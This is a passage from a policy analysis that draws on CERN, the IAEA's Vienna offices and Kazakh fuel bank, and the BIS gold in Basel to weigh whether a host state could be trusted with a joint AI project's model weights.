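The founders could have built a nuclear reactor as well as an accelerator, as the Americans had done at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Isidor Rabi, the American physicist whose 1950 proposal at UNESCO set the project in motion, firmly opposed the reactor. According to Krige in Physics Today (2004), Rabi reasoned that reactors were associated with atomic power, which was too important to national industry and defence for governments to pool. Each government would also want to protect its private atomic dealings with Washington. A joint laboratory could win support only if its equipment did not directly add to its members' industrial or military strength.

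The European planners reached the same conclusion. Kowarski wrote that they looked for a field that avoided the "taboos on uranium fission" but was close enough to it to benefit national atomic programmes. High-energy physics met both requirements. Strasser points out that a reactor would also have produced plutonium, the material for a bomb. In Shells and Pebbles' *CERN*, a historian of the laboratory describes the accelerator as a very expensive machine that had little or no direct military use and that no European country was willing to finance alone.

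The members put the same limits into the convention they signed in 1953. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

These choices removed most of the host's temptation. In the earlier model's terms, the accelerator had a low own-use value (U), because Switzerland could not have made a weapon with it and Swiss physicists could already use it as members. The sale value (S) was lower still, because a patron had no reason to pay for results it could read in a journal and could not have moved a machine buried in the ground.

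The superpowers benefited from CERN without any help from the host. Vannikov expected the United States to make extensive use of CERN's work despite not being a member. Krige found that American officials valued open research in Europe, partly because their own physicists were going back to weapons work. The officials also saw scientific exchanges as a discreet way to learn what Soviet and other foreign scientists could do, and Krige argues that CERN could serve as a base for such informal intelligence gathering. Switzerland would have had trouble charging for information that visitors could pick up in conversation.

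CERN's later history suggests that its members did not much fear that a host country would seize the site. In 1967 France and Switzerland agreed that CERN could expand across the border, and the larger accelerators of the following decades run under both countries. Many delegates in 1952 had considered France too dominant to be the host, and by 1967 it also had nuclear weapons, but the members still let it become a second host.

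Hosting CERN improved Switzerland's reputation, a benefit it would have lost by misbehaving. Swiss diplomats cited CERN as proof that neutrality was useful to other countries, and Strasser writes that CERN became part of the national identity, along with the Red Cross. This is good evidence that a host can benefit from being trusted. But the diplomats could boast about CERN because outsiders could see its work. A guarded AI site with few visitors and few publications would probably do less for the host's reputation, so the host would have less to lose by betraying its partners.

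### Could the laboratory have brought war to Geneva?

The most serious Swiss objection to CERN came from William Rappard, who was hardly an isolationist, having helped bring the League of Nations to Geneva in 1920. He thought the laboratory was not worth the risk. "Would Hitler's Germany have respected our territory," he asked, if Switzerland had been its partner in such an institute? Switzerland had escaped invasion in the Second World War, and Rappard feared that sharing a valuable laboratory with a belligerent might have given Germany a reason to attack.

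Geneva's communists issued a similar warning from the opposite political side. They complained that the Soviet Union had no part in the project and claimed that CERN would do military research for the United States under cover of Swiss neutrality. One of their leaders said Geneva would become a target if another war broke out. The party collected 7,634 signatures for a popular initiative to ban the laboratory from the canton. Strasser found that conservative newspapers also questioned whether CERN was compatible with neutrality.

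On 28 June 1953 the canton rejected the ban by more than two to one, and fewer people voted for it than had signed the proposal. Genève internationale gives the count as 16,528 to 7,332, while CERN and the CERN Courier give 16,539 to 7,332. Either way, about 69 per cent voted for the laboratory, slightly less than the "over 70%" that Kowarski remembered.

The timing of the vote helped the other members. It came eight months after they chose Geneva, but just before they signed the convention and almost a year before major excavation began. If the voters had rejected CERN, its members would have lost some planning work and could have reconsidered Arnhem. The members of a joint AI project would want to settle any such vote before they spent billions on a site. The vote might also be harder to win. Picot and his colleagues could tell people that CERN would have no secrets, but supporters of an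 AI project could not say that about a building that held guarded model weights.

Rappard's fear never came true, but CERN was not much of a test. No war has reached Switzerland since 1953, and an army that captured the laboratory would have gained little beyond equipment and published physics. Model weights would be a stronger reason to attack. An invader might want to take them, or to destroy the site so that the members could not use it.

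Rappard also identified the danger of invasion, which the earlier model leaves out. Extra rent and the threat of penalties can give a host reasons to keep its word, but they do nothing to stop an invader that does not need the host's consent. The members could plan to erase the weights if troops approached. That would deny the invader the AI model, but the members would lose the use of the site and would need to keep and guard a copy elsewhere.

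### Satellites without rockets

Auger and the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, another of CERN's founders, began planning a European space organisation in 1959. They wanted to repeat what had worked in Geneva, but space research raised a problem that accelerators had not, because rockets that launch satellites can also carry warheads. The rocket that put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in 1957 was also the Soviet Union's first nuclear ballistic missile.

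The Swiss government moved early because it feared that NATO, which had its own plans for European space research, would take over the project. Petitpierre sent scientists to the talks, hoping to shape the organisation before others did. CERN's director-general warned Petitpierre's ministry that the main difficulty would be keeping the military from interfering.

In April 1960 Britain proposed to base the European programme on Blue Streak, an obsolete ballistic missile that it hoped to convert to civilian use. Some scientists thought this would give the project a military flavour. Among the neutral countries, a Swiss delegate was also troubled that nobody had invited Austria, and Sweden insisted that the planners officially inform the Soviet Union. When the talks stalled, Switzerland offered to help convene a conference of governments, and the other delegations accepted.

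Sweden flatly refused the Blue Streak plan that autumn, and Switzerland also opposed it. In 1962 the governments divided the work between two bodies. The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), with ten members, would build satellites and do science. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), with six European members and Australia, would build the rocket. Switzerland and Sweden joined ESRO but not ELDO. Austria also stayed out of ELDO. Strasser does not list Austria among ESRO's ten members, although the Swiss foreign minister called it a member in April 1962.

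Switzerland had several reasons to stay out of the launcher body:

- Its government considered rockets too closely tied to the military and political interests of the larger states to be compatible with neutrality.
- Its army did not want to develop missiles and wished to follow space research only to understand threats from above.
- Its industry did not expect launchers to be profitable enough to justify the investment.

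Because all these reasons favoured refusal, the Swiss case does not show how strong the neutrality objection was by itself. Switzerland gave up a programme that neither its generals nor its companies wanted. It might have thought harder if the rocket had promised large profits, as a frontier AI project might. Sweden is a slightly better test, since Strasser attributes its refusal to the political risks of cooperating on dual-use technology and mentions no lack of commercial interest. Money also affected the wider decision to create two bodies, because a rocket cost far more to develop than a satellite.

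Friedrich Wahlen, who had succeeded Petitpierre as foreign minister, explained in a letter of April 1962 why ESRO was acceptable. The members had to adopt its budget unanimously, so any state that suspected military work could block the money. Every member had the right to have its citizens take part in any experiment. ESRO would also publish all its experimental results, which Wahlen thought was perhaps the most effective safeguard, because military research needed secrecy. He admitted that some powers might still use the organisation to increase their military strength in indirect ways that would be difficult to detect.

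None of ESRO's laboratories went to Switzerland. Strasser argues that this was because satellites, unlike nuclear research, did not seem to have military uses, so nobody needed a neutral site to prove that the work was peaceful. The European laboratory for molecular biology, which Switzerland also helped to create, went to Heidelberg in West Germany.

This suggests that neutral ground was most useful for a narrow range of projects. Governments had little need of it for satellites or biology, which worried nobody. Switzerland would not join a rocket programme or host one. A Swiss site was valuable for CERN because its subject was alarming, and the Swiss accepted the project because its machine was harmless enough.

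### Would Switzerland take a secret project?

A joint project that trained a frontier model and kept the weights secret would resemble the rocket programme much more than the accelerator. The weights would have military value, and the members could not publish them without giving the system to everyone. Switzerland would have had to refuse such a project under the terms it set in 1951 and repeated in 1962. Belfield's plan, in which American security agencies would guard a project for the United States and its allies, violates all three parts of the original condition.

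Strasser's evidence gives some support to the objection that these terms are more than sixty years old and that a Swiss government could now choose others. In 1951 openness to Eastern Europe was supposedly non-negotiable, but by the time Switzerland signed the convention in 1953 it had settled for a right to apply, subject to a veto by any member. The ministry had once threatened to give up CERN to avoid a Western club, but by the mid-1960s it was organising one for molecular biology. Switzerland wanted only Western European members and opposed UNESCO's plan to open the organisation to the whole of Europe.

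Other parts of the policy lasted longer. Switzerland still objected to a NATO role in European science in 1966, and it asked the biologists not to seek money from American foundations. A European AI project would therefore have had a better chance than one led by the United States. Switzerland also kept its rules against secrecy and joint military work when it joined ESRO. We cannot tell from molecular biology whether it would have relaxed these rules later, because the subject seemed to have no military use at the time.

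A Swiss government that wanted the project could argue that secrecy now has a different purpose. In the 1950s a locked laboratory suggested weapons research. An AI project might lock up its weights to keep them from criminals and hostile states, even if all its own work was civilian. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders could not easily check that the work was civilian. A model that writes software for a hospital may also be able to help an army, and the members could put it to military use without changing anything a visitor to the site would see.

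Two of Wahlen's safeguards would still work in a secret project. The host could have a veto over the budget, and it could place its own citizens in every team. The veto would not necessarily endanger the weights, though the other members might dislike giving one small country so much power. Having citizens in every team would reassure the Swiss that they were not sheltering a weapons programme, but it would also put people who answer to Swiss law, and perhaps to Swiss intelligence, close to the weights. That access would make it easier for the host to copy the weights covertly.

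The members could instead divide the project, as the space planners did. The International Center for Future Generations has proposed separating the researchers from the computers. Switzerland could host a centre that published its work on safety and testing, much like the one Fischer and Wenger had in mind, while states with fewer objections to secrecy kept the weights. This would fit the old Swiss conditions fairly well, but the members would still have to find another country they trusted to protect the weights from theft.

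## The IAEA's offices in Vienna and its uranium in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, promotes civil nuclear power and sends inspectors to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Unlike CERN, which could publish everything, the IAEA has to keep secrets, because its inspectors learn how other countries' nuclear plants work and where their records of nuclear material contain discrepancies. It keeps this information in files in Vienna. Since 2019 it has also owned a store of uranium for reactor fuel at Oskemen (Ust-Kamenogorsk in Russian) in eastern Kazakhstan. A spy can copy a file without removing it, as a host could with model weights, but stealing uranium requires carrying it away.

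### How Moscow and Washington agreed on Vienna

Austria had only just become neutral when governments began looking for a site for the IAEA. According to Austria in USA's *Austrians as Cold War Mediators*, the Soviet Union made neutrality its condition for the 1955 State Treaty, which ended the four-power occupation. The United States did not much like Austrian neutrality but accepted it to get the occupying armies out.

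*Neutral Austria as the Site of International Organizations* (Knoll and Röhrlich, 2024) uses several archives to reconstruct how Vienna became the IAEA's seat. The Soviet Union was the first to suggest the city, largely because Austria was neutral, but it would also have accepted Geneva. In the first half of 1956, Austria formally told the United Nations that it wanted to host the agency.

Putting the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna had little support in Washington at first. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted the headquarters in the United States, with Geneva as its second choice. In 1955 the American government had turned down a Soviet proposal for a summit in Vienna because it did not want Austria's neutrality to look like an attractive example to other countries. The British feared that Austria would drift towards the non-aligned states.

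Vienna's supporters in the State Department eventually won the argument. They saw Austria as militarily neutral but politically Western, and thought it would be risky to refuse the country support that the Soviet Union was willing to give. Moscow wanted a host outside the Western alliance, while Austria's Western politics reassured Washington. This complicates the premise that rivals accept a small host because it belongs to no bloc, since Washington might have rejected a host with no leanings at all.

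The agreement soon survived a crisis. In autumn 1956 some 180,000 Hungarians fled to Austria after the Soviet Union crushed their revolution. The Austrian government feared that Moscow would punish it for taking them in by withdrawing its support for Vienna, but Moscow did not. In July 1959 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain jointly asked Austria to host a planned organisation for monitoring nuclear tests, as the N.Z. Press Association's *A-TEST BAN BODY* reported at the time. This is much better evidence than CERN that rival powers will place a shared institution in a small neutral state, although in both cases they were thinking mainly of offices.

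Early plans for the IAEA included a pool of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Knoll and Röhrlich found that the US government feared that storing it in Austria could give the Soviet Union a reason to invade. William Rappard had raised much the same fear about the laboratory in Geneva. The Austrians quickly replied to the Americans that the agency could manage the material without keeping it at its headquarters.

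### What Austria promised

The two sides signed the IAEA's *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Republic of Austria* (1957) on 11 December 1957, and it came into force on 1 March 1958. Its main terms were generous:

- Austria gave the agency permanent use of its premises and had to ensure that nobody dispossessed it of any part of them without its consent.
- Austrian officials could enter on duty only with the director general's consent and on his conditions.
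- Austria could not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate the agency's property, wherever it was, and the agency's archives were inviolable.
- Austria could not censor or intercept official communications, and the agency could use codes and sealed diplomatic bags.
- The agency paid no taxes, and could import scientific and industrial equipment free of customs duties and import restrictions.
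- If the supply of electricity or water failed, Austria had to treat the agency's needs as equal to those of its own essential government bodies.

A joint AI project would want nearly all of this, including the clauses on imports and electricity, which would matter much more to a data centre than they did to an office. It would have to update the definition of archives, which covers documents, films and sound recordings, to include model weights. The clause on property is wider and might already protect the weights, but the members would be unwise to leave that to interpretation.

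The agreement describes the site as extraterritorial, but Austrian law and courts still apply there unless the agreement or one of the agency's own regulations overrides them. If Austria disputes such a regulation, the regulation stays in force until the two sides settle the dispute. Austria also agreed to guard the boundary with its own police, so the agency relies for protection on a government that might itself want to enter without permission.

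### Better terms than Geneva

Knoll and Röhrlich conclude that neutrality was one of several factors that brought international organisations to Austria, though Austrians generally believe it was the reason. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) moved to Vienna in 1965 from Geneva, which was just as neutral. Switzerland had refused OPEC the privileges that other international organisations enjoyed, and Austria made a much better offer.

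Neutrality mattered even less the following year, when Vienna competed with New York, Geneva, Athens, Istanbul, Nairobi and Paris to host the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). Austria mentioned its neutrality in its application, but also promoted its industry as useful to developing countries. It lobbied hard in Europe and the global South, where it emphasised shared political interests instead. It also offered tax concessions and agreed to pay for the entire UN building.

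That last promise reversed Vernon's obsolescing bargain, because the host had spent money it could not recover and the guests could threaten to leave. OPEC hinted several times in the early 1970s that it might return to Geneva. Bruno Kreisky, the Austrian chancellor, told his cabinet that losing it would be very regrettable, because he considered its presence a political security measure of the highest order. The members of an AI project would have similar leverage if the host paid for the buildings and power lines, but a state as small as Austria could hardly afford the chips as well.

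Kreisky also claimed that a UN headquarters would do more for Austria's security than a large army and cost less. Knoll and Röhrlich are sceptical, arguing that politicians used this claim mainly to persuade voters to pay for the buildings, and that it became prominent just as terrorism was making international organisations more dangerous to host. In December 1975 terrorists took hostages at OPEC's headquarters and shot three people dead. A few years later the opposition launched a popular petition against the cost of a new conference centre. Austrian governments clearly valued hosting highly, but voters did not always agree, and a future government could value it less.

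The Austrian policy has nevertheless lasted. Klausnitzer (2024), in *The Development of Austria’s Amtssitzpolitik (Host State Policy) in the Second Republic*, counts 52 international organisations and institutions in and around Vienna. He asked 14 academics and officials what had shaped the policy, and concluded that principles and status had mattered most in the early decades, while economic benefits and competition from other cities had since grown more important. The panel was small, and many of its members worked for the Austrian state or the city. But if they are right, a modern host protects its reputation partly because hosting is profitable, so a buyer could offer it enough money to compromise that reputation.

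### Files worth copying

Austria could have seized very little of physical value from the IAEA. Its first headquarters were in the Grand Hotel on Vienna's Ringstrasse, where an open seizure would have yielded desks and typewriters and caused a diplomatic disaster. The agency's laboratory would not have been much more valuable to Austria. *The Global Experiment* describes the dispute in 1958 over whether the agency should have one. Supporters wanted it to measure radioactive samples and calibrate other laboratories' instruments. The Soviet delegate dismissed this as "minor activities" that existing laboratories could do. The agency eventually operated laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, under a separate agreement with Austria that the IAEA's board approved in February 1982.

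Austria also had little use for nuclear knowledge. It has never had nuclear weapons or proposed a programme to build them, according to the University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA*. It has banned nuclear power generation since 1978, and its only reactor is a small research reactor. Switzerland had atomic ambitions of its own, so Austria is the better example of a host that could not exploit what it held.

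The inspectors' files, however, were valuable even though Austria had no nuclear industry. A government under inspection would like to know what the inspectors suspect, which of its citizens have talked to them and which sites they plan to visit. Its enemies would like to know what the inspectors have found. Someone could copy the files and sell them to either side without anything going missing.

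Austria does not seem to have raided the IAEA or traded its secrets. There is no public evidence that it did either, and the headquarters agreement has lasted almost seventy years. We cannot be as sure that it never secretly copied the agency's information, since a successful operation would leave little evidence. But Austria had good reasons not to spy. It wanted more organisations to come, it had spent heavily on their buildings, and any foreign intelligence service interested in the agency could send its own people to Vienna without Austria's help.

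### Other countries' spies

Those services took an interest in the IAEA. In December 2004 American officials told reporters that the United States had intercepted dozens of phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, and Iranian diplomats. The US government was looking for grounds to oppose his reappointment. In 2013 press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), listed the IAEA among the NSA's targets. In May 2025 the IAEA told its member states that Iran had collected and analysed some of its highly confidential documents. The documents may not have leaked in Vienna, but Iran had a clear reason to want them because the IAEA was investigating its nuclear programme.

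In all of these cases, the agency's own member states spied on it, including the largest contributor to its budget. None of the cases depended on the host being greedy. The clause against interception did not help because it bound only Austria.

The headquarters agreement even made spying easier in one respect, because it entitles every member state to a permanent mission in Vienna with the same immunities as an embassy, and extends privileges to the missions' advisers and clerical staff. A government can send intelligence officers as mission staff, and if the Austrian police catch one, Austria can usually only expel him. A joint AI project would need some contact with its members' governments, but it could hold council meetings in another city and allow no permanent missions near the machines.

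Austrian law gave the police another reason not to act. The criminal code punishes anyone who runs or supports a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of Austria", so spying on a foreign government or an international organisation has often fallen outside that offence when it did not harm Austria. A separate offence covers military intelligence work for a foreign state, but much of the information a spy would want from the IAEA is not military in the ordinary sense. This leniency suits a country that relies on its role as a meeting place, because it helps Austria avoid taking sides in other states' disputes.

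In spring 2024, after police arrested a former Austrian intelligence official on suspicion of working for Russia, the justice minister, Alma Zadić, proposed making it a crime to spy on international organisations based in Austria. Such a law would allow the police to investigate a technician who copied weights for a foreign government, even if the spying did not harm Austria. It would not remove diplomatic immunity or let the police enter an inviolable building uninvited. AI project members could require the host to pass a similar law before they delivered any chips.

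The lenient law also makes it harder to tell whether a host is guilty. A government can tolerate a covert copy by failing to investigate, and if it has always ignored foreign spies, it can defend its inaction as ordinary neutrality.

### A reserve for governments that cannot buy fuel

In Kazakhstan, the IAEA owns a fuel bank of low-enriched uranium (LEU), a last resort for states that cannot buy LEU in any other way. Most power reactors run on LEU, in which the share of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised from less than 1 per cent to a few per cent. The plants that make LEU can also enrich uranium to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. A country that fears losing its fuel supply for political reasons has a respectable excuse for building an enrichment plant, and the fuel bank is meant to remove that excuse.

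The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-governmental organisation, started the project in 2006 with $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments contributed another $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank on 3 December 2010. The agency set out its requirements for a host in May 2011, and Kazakhstan volunteered.

Kazakhstan is the ninth-largest country in the world by area and has a military alliance with Russia, so it is neither small nor neutral. The reasons for choosing it were almost the opposite of the argument for a host that cannot use what it holds. When the two sides signed the host agreement in 2015, the IAEA quoted its director general, Yukiya Amano, as saying that Kazakhstan was well suited because it was the largest uranium producer and had expertise in peaceful nuclear technology. Kazakhstan also had a record of giving up dangerous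 material. It surrendered the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Chapple's *Project Sapphire* recounts how it allowed the United States to fly out a large quantity of weapons-grade uranium in the 1990s.

Choosing the site went less smoothly. Kazakhstan proposed the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in 2012, but reports in February 2013 said that the bank would go elsewhere because of earthquake risk and local opposition. A year later the negotiators were still discussing Ulba, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement*. The bank eventually went to Ulba despite the reported opposition, whereas Geneva's voters had been able to decide whether to host CERN.

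### The 2015 host agreement

The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the agreement on 27 August 2015, and it entered into force on 31 January 2017. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016) contains the full text. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan may not search, confiscate or expropriate it. The bank can hold up to 60 standard cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in enrichment, with no more than 4.95 per cent uranium-235. This time the definition of archives includes computer data.

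Kazakhstan has wider access than Austria had in Vienna. Its officials do not need the director general's consent to enter for safety inspections or for actual or threatened emergencies, nor do the plant's staff for routine work. The operator has to record every such visit and report it to the IAEA as soon as possible. These exceptions are sensible for a warehouse inside somebody else's factory. In an AI data centre, however, a fire alarm could give the host's technicians a few hours beside machines holding readable weights, and the entry records would not show whether anyone had copied them.

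Kazakhstan also provides the guards. The agency, which owns the uranium, can add its own locks and seals and install equipment to detect anyone moving, damaging or seizing it. Its staff have a permanent right of access, though Kazakhstan may escort them. This arrangement works well for cylinders because inspectors can still discover that one is missing after it has been taken.

The agreement's penalties are mild. If Kazakhstan seriously breaks the agreement, the IAEA can end it with a year's notice, and Kazakhstan must pay to move the uranium bank abroad. Three arbitrators would settle any dispute. A host that had openly seized the uranium would be unlikely to pay for its removal, so these terms are more useful against neglect or a dispute over costs than against theft.

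The IAEA pays Kazakhstan one euro a year to store the uranium, and Kazakhstan covers the electricity, heating and local staff, so almost the whole value of remaining the host (V in the model) is prestige. Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان* describes the fuel bank as a way for Kazakhstan to turn its disarmament record into lasting diplomatic capital. Like Austria, Kazakhstan was willing to pay for a reputation as a trustworthy host, which supports the premise that such a reputation is valuable. How much Kazakhstan would give up to keep that reputation is unknown, because nobody has offered it anything substantial for the uranium.

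The agreement runs for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives at least a year's notice. The first term ends in January 2027, so the deadline for preventing renewal was January 2026. A similar clause in an AI project's agreement would let the host ask for more at each renewal, perhaps just when the weights had become most valuable.

### Ninety tonnes and the railways

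Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency also needed the cooperation of the country's neighbours. It reached transit agreements with Russia in June 2015 and with China in April 2017. The French company Orano sent the first 32 cylinders in 2019. They travelled by lorry to a French port, by ship to Russia and then by train. The journey took more than four weeks, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. Kazakhstan's state uranium company, Kazatomprom, supplied the other 28. It had mined the uranium at home but had to have it enriched in Russia.

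The deliveries filled the bank with 90 tonnes of LEU, enough to load a 1,000-megawatt reactor once or refuel it three times. Donors pledged $150 million to set the bank up and run it until 2036. The Astana Times reported in 2015 that NTI called it the first international fuel bank not controlled by a single country. That is true of its ownership, but a government that needed the fuel would probably have to ship it through Russia or China. Either could delay a delivery to a country it disliked, even without control of the bank.

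The uranium is still in Kazakhstan. Vologodskaya (2026) reported in January, in *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений*, that all 60 cylinders had passed ultrasonic tests, 24 in 2023 and the rest in 2024. An IAEA team reviewed the site's safety and security in September 2025, according to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025). The plant has said that nobody has asked for the fuel since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. Kazakhstan has therefore never had to release material to a state that it or its neighbours would rather have refused.

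### Why seizure would pay so little

Kazakhstan could do little with the bank's uranium. The country has no plant to enrich it further, which is why Kazatomprom used a Russian one for its own delivery. It also has no working nuclear power industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan updates on nuclear energy, uranium plans*, so it could not use the uranium as reactor fuel at home.

Kazakhstan would gain little by selling the bank's uranium, because it already sells far more of its own. Kazatomprom's group sold 18,500 tonnes of uranium in 2025. Producing a tonne of LEU at the bank's maximum enrichment takes roughly ten tonnes of natural uranium, so the whole reserve represents about 900 tonnes, or a twentieth of one year's sales. Enrichment adds to its price, but the uranium still cost less than the donors' $150 million, which also covered many years of operating costs. Stealing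 it would alarm the utilities in Switzerland, the Czech Republic and Japan that have signed supply contracts with Kazatomprom, and so put a much larger legal business at risk.

Kazakhstan's powerful neighbours have no reason to pay for the bank's contents or to threaten the country over them. Russia enriches uranium on a large scale and keeps its own guaranteed reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, and China also has enrichment plants. The buyer's gain, B in the earlier model, is therefore close to zero for the two great powers best placed to put pressure on the host, and this protects the bank more than any clause in the host agreement does.

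Some buyers would gain something from the stock. At 4.95 per cent, 90 tonnes of LEU would contain about 4.5 tonnes of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb. A country with its own centrifuges could therefore turn the stock into material for more than a hundred weapons, even after losses, and most of the enrichment work would already be done. But it would have to move 60 cylinders, each holding 1.5 tonnes of uranium, past the agency's sensors and out of the country. Inspectors would soon notice, and other governments would have time to stop the shipment.

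Model weights have none of these protections. A thief could copy them, and inspectors would find nothing missing. A great power on the host's border might also want the weights badly, unless its own AI was as good. The Kazakh bank has succeeded mostly because it holds low-enriched uranium.

Iran's uranium would be a harder test. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Kazakhstan ready to store Irans enriched uranium* cites the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that Kazakhstan was willing to take Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium if Tehran and Washington reached a deal. Al Bayan puts the stock at about 440 kilograms, enriched to 60 per cent. It would contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, a small fraction of the amount in the fuel bank, but it would be far easier to move and much closer to use in a weapon. Specialists told Al Bayan that the fuel bank had no legal authority to accept such material,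 and that Kazakhstan would need a separate agreement, a new facility and more money. Kazakhstan still could not enrich the uranium to weapons grade, but it would hold material that others might pay a great deal or make serious threats to get.

### Germany's plan for an enrichment plant

Germany had proposed a more ambitious answer to the same problem in 2007, and added details in 2008. Under the plan of its foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, a host state would hand administration of part of its territory to the IAEA, and a commercial company would build and run a new enrichment plant there. A group of interested countries would arrange the financing, and the IAEA would control the supply of fuel from the plant according to agreed rules. Customers could then rely on enrichment services that no single supplier country could cut off for political reasons.

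An enrichment plant would have given the host much more to seize than a stock of LEU, because a plant can keep producing after a stock would have run out. A government that took control of one could try to make material for weapons. Germany's proposal addressed this risk partly through ownership and partly through technology. The supplier would deliver the centrifuges as a "black box", so the operators could use them without learning how to build them. A host that took over the plant could not copy the machines or easily repair them. It might still be able to run them for a while, and with enough time even a limited plant could produce something dangerous.

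An AI project could use the black-box approach by keeping the weights encrypted and running them only on sealed hardware. The comparison is partly encouraging, but the host of an enrichment plant would need to keep the centrifuges running, while the host of an AI project would need to break the seal just once. It would then have a complete copy of the weights that the supplier could not degrade.

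Internationalised ground would have made a seizure more clearly illegal, but the same army would still have been nearest. The IAEA's headquarters in Vienna are also extraterritorial, and Austrian police still stand at the boundary. If the host cut off the roads and electricity, the agency would have to rely on other governments to intervene, just as it would in Kazakhstan.

The enrichment plant that Germany proposed was never built. The IAEA's members instead paid for a store of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, and Kazakhstan received no centrifuges.

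## Central-bank gold and the Bank for International Settlements in Basel

Gold is easier to move and sell than reactor fuel, and every government has a use for it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, has held gold on their behalf since it opened in Basel in 1930. Treaties protect this gold from seizure, even in wartime. In March 1939, a few days after the German army occupied Prague, Germany obtained about 23 tonnes of Czechoslovak gold through the BIS. Bank staff in Basel and London carried out an order that had the required signatures, and Switzerland seized nothing.

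### Why the founders chose Basel

The BIS began as part of the Young Plan for settling Germany's First World War reparations. It was to collect Germany's payments and pass them on to the creditor countries. The central banks of Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan founded it with a group of American banks, so the debtor and its creditors had to agree on a location.

The bankers who drafted the plans for the Bank for International Settlements at Baden-Baden in autumn 1929 disagreed about where to put it. The British wanted London, but "the Latins remained violently opposed", according to Time's *Foreign News*. Germany objected to Brussels. After that, The Spectator's *The International Bank* (1929) concluded, "it had to be a Swiss town". The delegates ruled out Geneva, perhaps because the League of Nations was there, and chose Basel, which had excellent railway connections. The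 Belgians refused to sign at Baden-Baden, and Time reported that another delegate had to follow them to Brussels to reassure them and get them to sign.

The Harvard professor Georges Doriot thought Frankfurt, Cologne or another German city might have been a better site than Basel, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Warum Basel* (1929). A German site would have put the reparations within reach of the German government, which had the strongest motive to take them back.

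The choice of Basel supports the premise that rivals will accept a neutral host. It is stronger evidence than CERN or the IAEA because these governments were placing money as well as offices under Swiss law. They wanted a country that none of them objected to, and Switzerland's size does not seem to have mattered to them.

### Immunity in peace and war

Switzerland made its promises in a convention of 20 January 1930, which the BIS's *Basic Texts* (2019) reprints. It agreed to give the bank a charter with the force of law, and not to repeal or amend the charter without the consent of the six other governments that signed. An arbitral tribunal would settle disputes. The convention was to last 15 years, but in June 1930 it became valid for as long as the bank existed. Switzerland therefore never had a renewal date at which it could demand better terms, whereas Kazakhstan has one with the fuel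 bank.

Article 10 of the charter makes the bank's property, and everything others deposit with it, immune "in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, requisition, seizure and confiscation. The same article rules out any prohibition or restriction on exporting gold.

The charter bound only Switzerland, but the BIS kept gold in several countries. A similar clause in the founders' agreement with Germany covered the territory of the other parties. The governments thought the wording of both clauses was unclear and replaced it in the Brussels Protocol of July 1936. The protocol names 16 governments, including those of Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Poland and Switzerland. It gives assets that another institution holds for the BIS the same immunity as assets on the BIS's own premises, so gold in a London vault was as well protected as gold in Basel. Countries were still joining decades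 later, and the UK Parliament's *Protocol regarding the Immunities of the Bank of International Settlements* (1936) lists China's signature in 1997 and Chile's ratification in 2005.

The 1987 headquarters agreement between Switzerland and the BIS makes the bank's archives inviolable, including "any data media", a phrase that would cover model weights.

### The order from Prague

Czechoslovakia's national bank had entrusted gold to the BIS, which kept it at the Bank of England in a numbered account under the BIS's name. Transferring the gold to its next holder thus involved three institutions in three countries, each taking instructions from the one before.

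German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. The next day Sir John Simon, Britain's finance minister, told the House of Commons that the government had asked the Bank of England to consult it before making any exceptional transfers of Czechoslovak gold (Hansard, 1939).

On 18 March František Peroutka, director general of the national bank in Prague, and Josef Malík, head of its foreign currency department, signed an order asking the BIS to transfer the London gold to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. Michálek (2017), in *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*, uses Czech archives to trace what followed. Malík later escaped to Paris, and in October he wrote to the president of the BIS that he and Peroutka had acted under pressure.

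On 21 March the BIS passed on the instruction, asking the Bank of England to move about £5.6 million of gold from the BIS's account No. 2 to its account No. 17. According to the Bank of England's unpublished history of the war years, the staff were "fairly sure" No. 2 was Czechoslovak and believed No. 17 was the Reichsbank's. They made the transfer the same day and moved a small further amount on the 22nd. By the end of the month all the gold had left No. 17, about £4 million of it to the Belgian and Dutch central banks and the rest to buyers in London.

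According to Michálek, the Czechoslovak government later put the transfer at 1,845 ingots containing 23,087 kilograms of pure gold, about half of what the country lost in 1939 and 1940. The Germans did not move the national bank's gold coins from Prague to Berlin until June 1940, so Czechoslovakia lost the gold it had sent abroad for safety fifteen months before it lost the coins it had kept at home.

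In its own account, the BIS says that it decided to honour the order, which "later transpired" to have been given under duress. Malík's letter did come later, but the BIS already had ample reason to ask whether the men who signed the order were free. The order reached Basel within days of the occupation, which was front-page news, and it gave the national reserve to the occupier's central bank.

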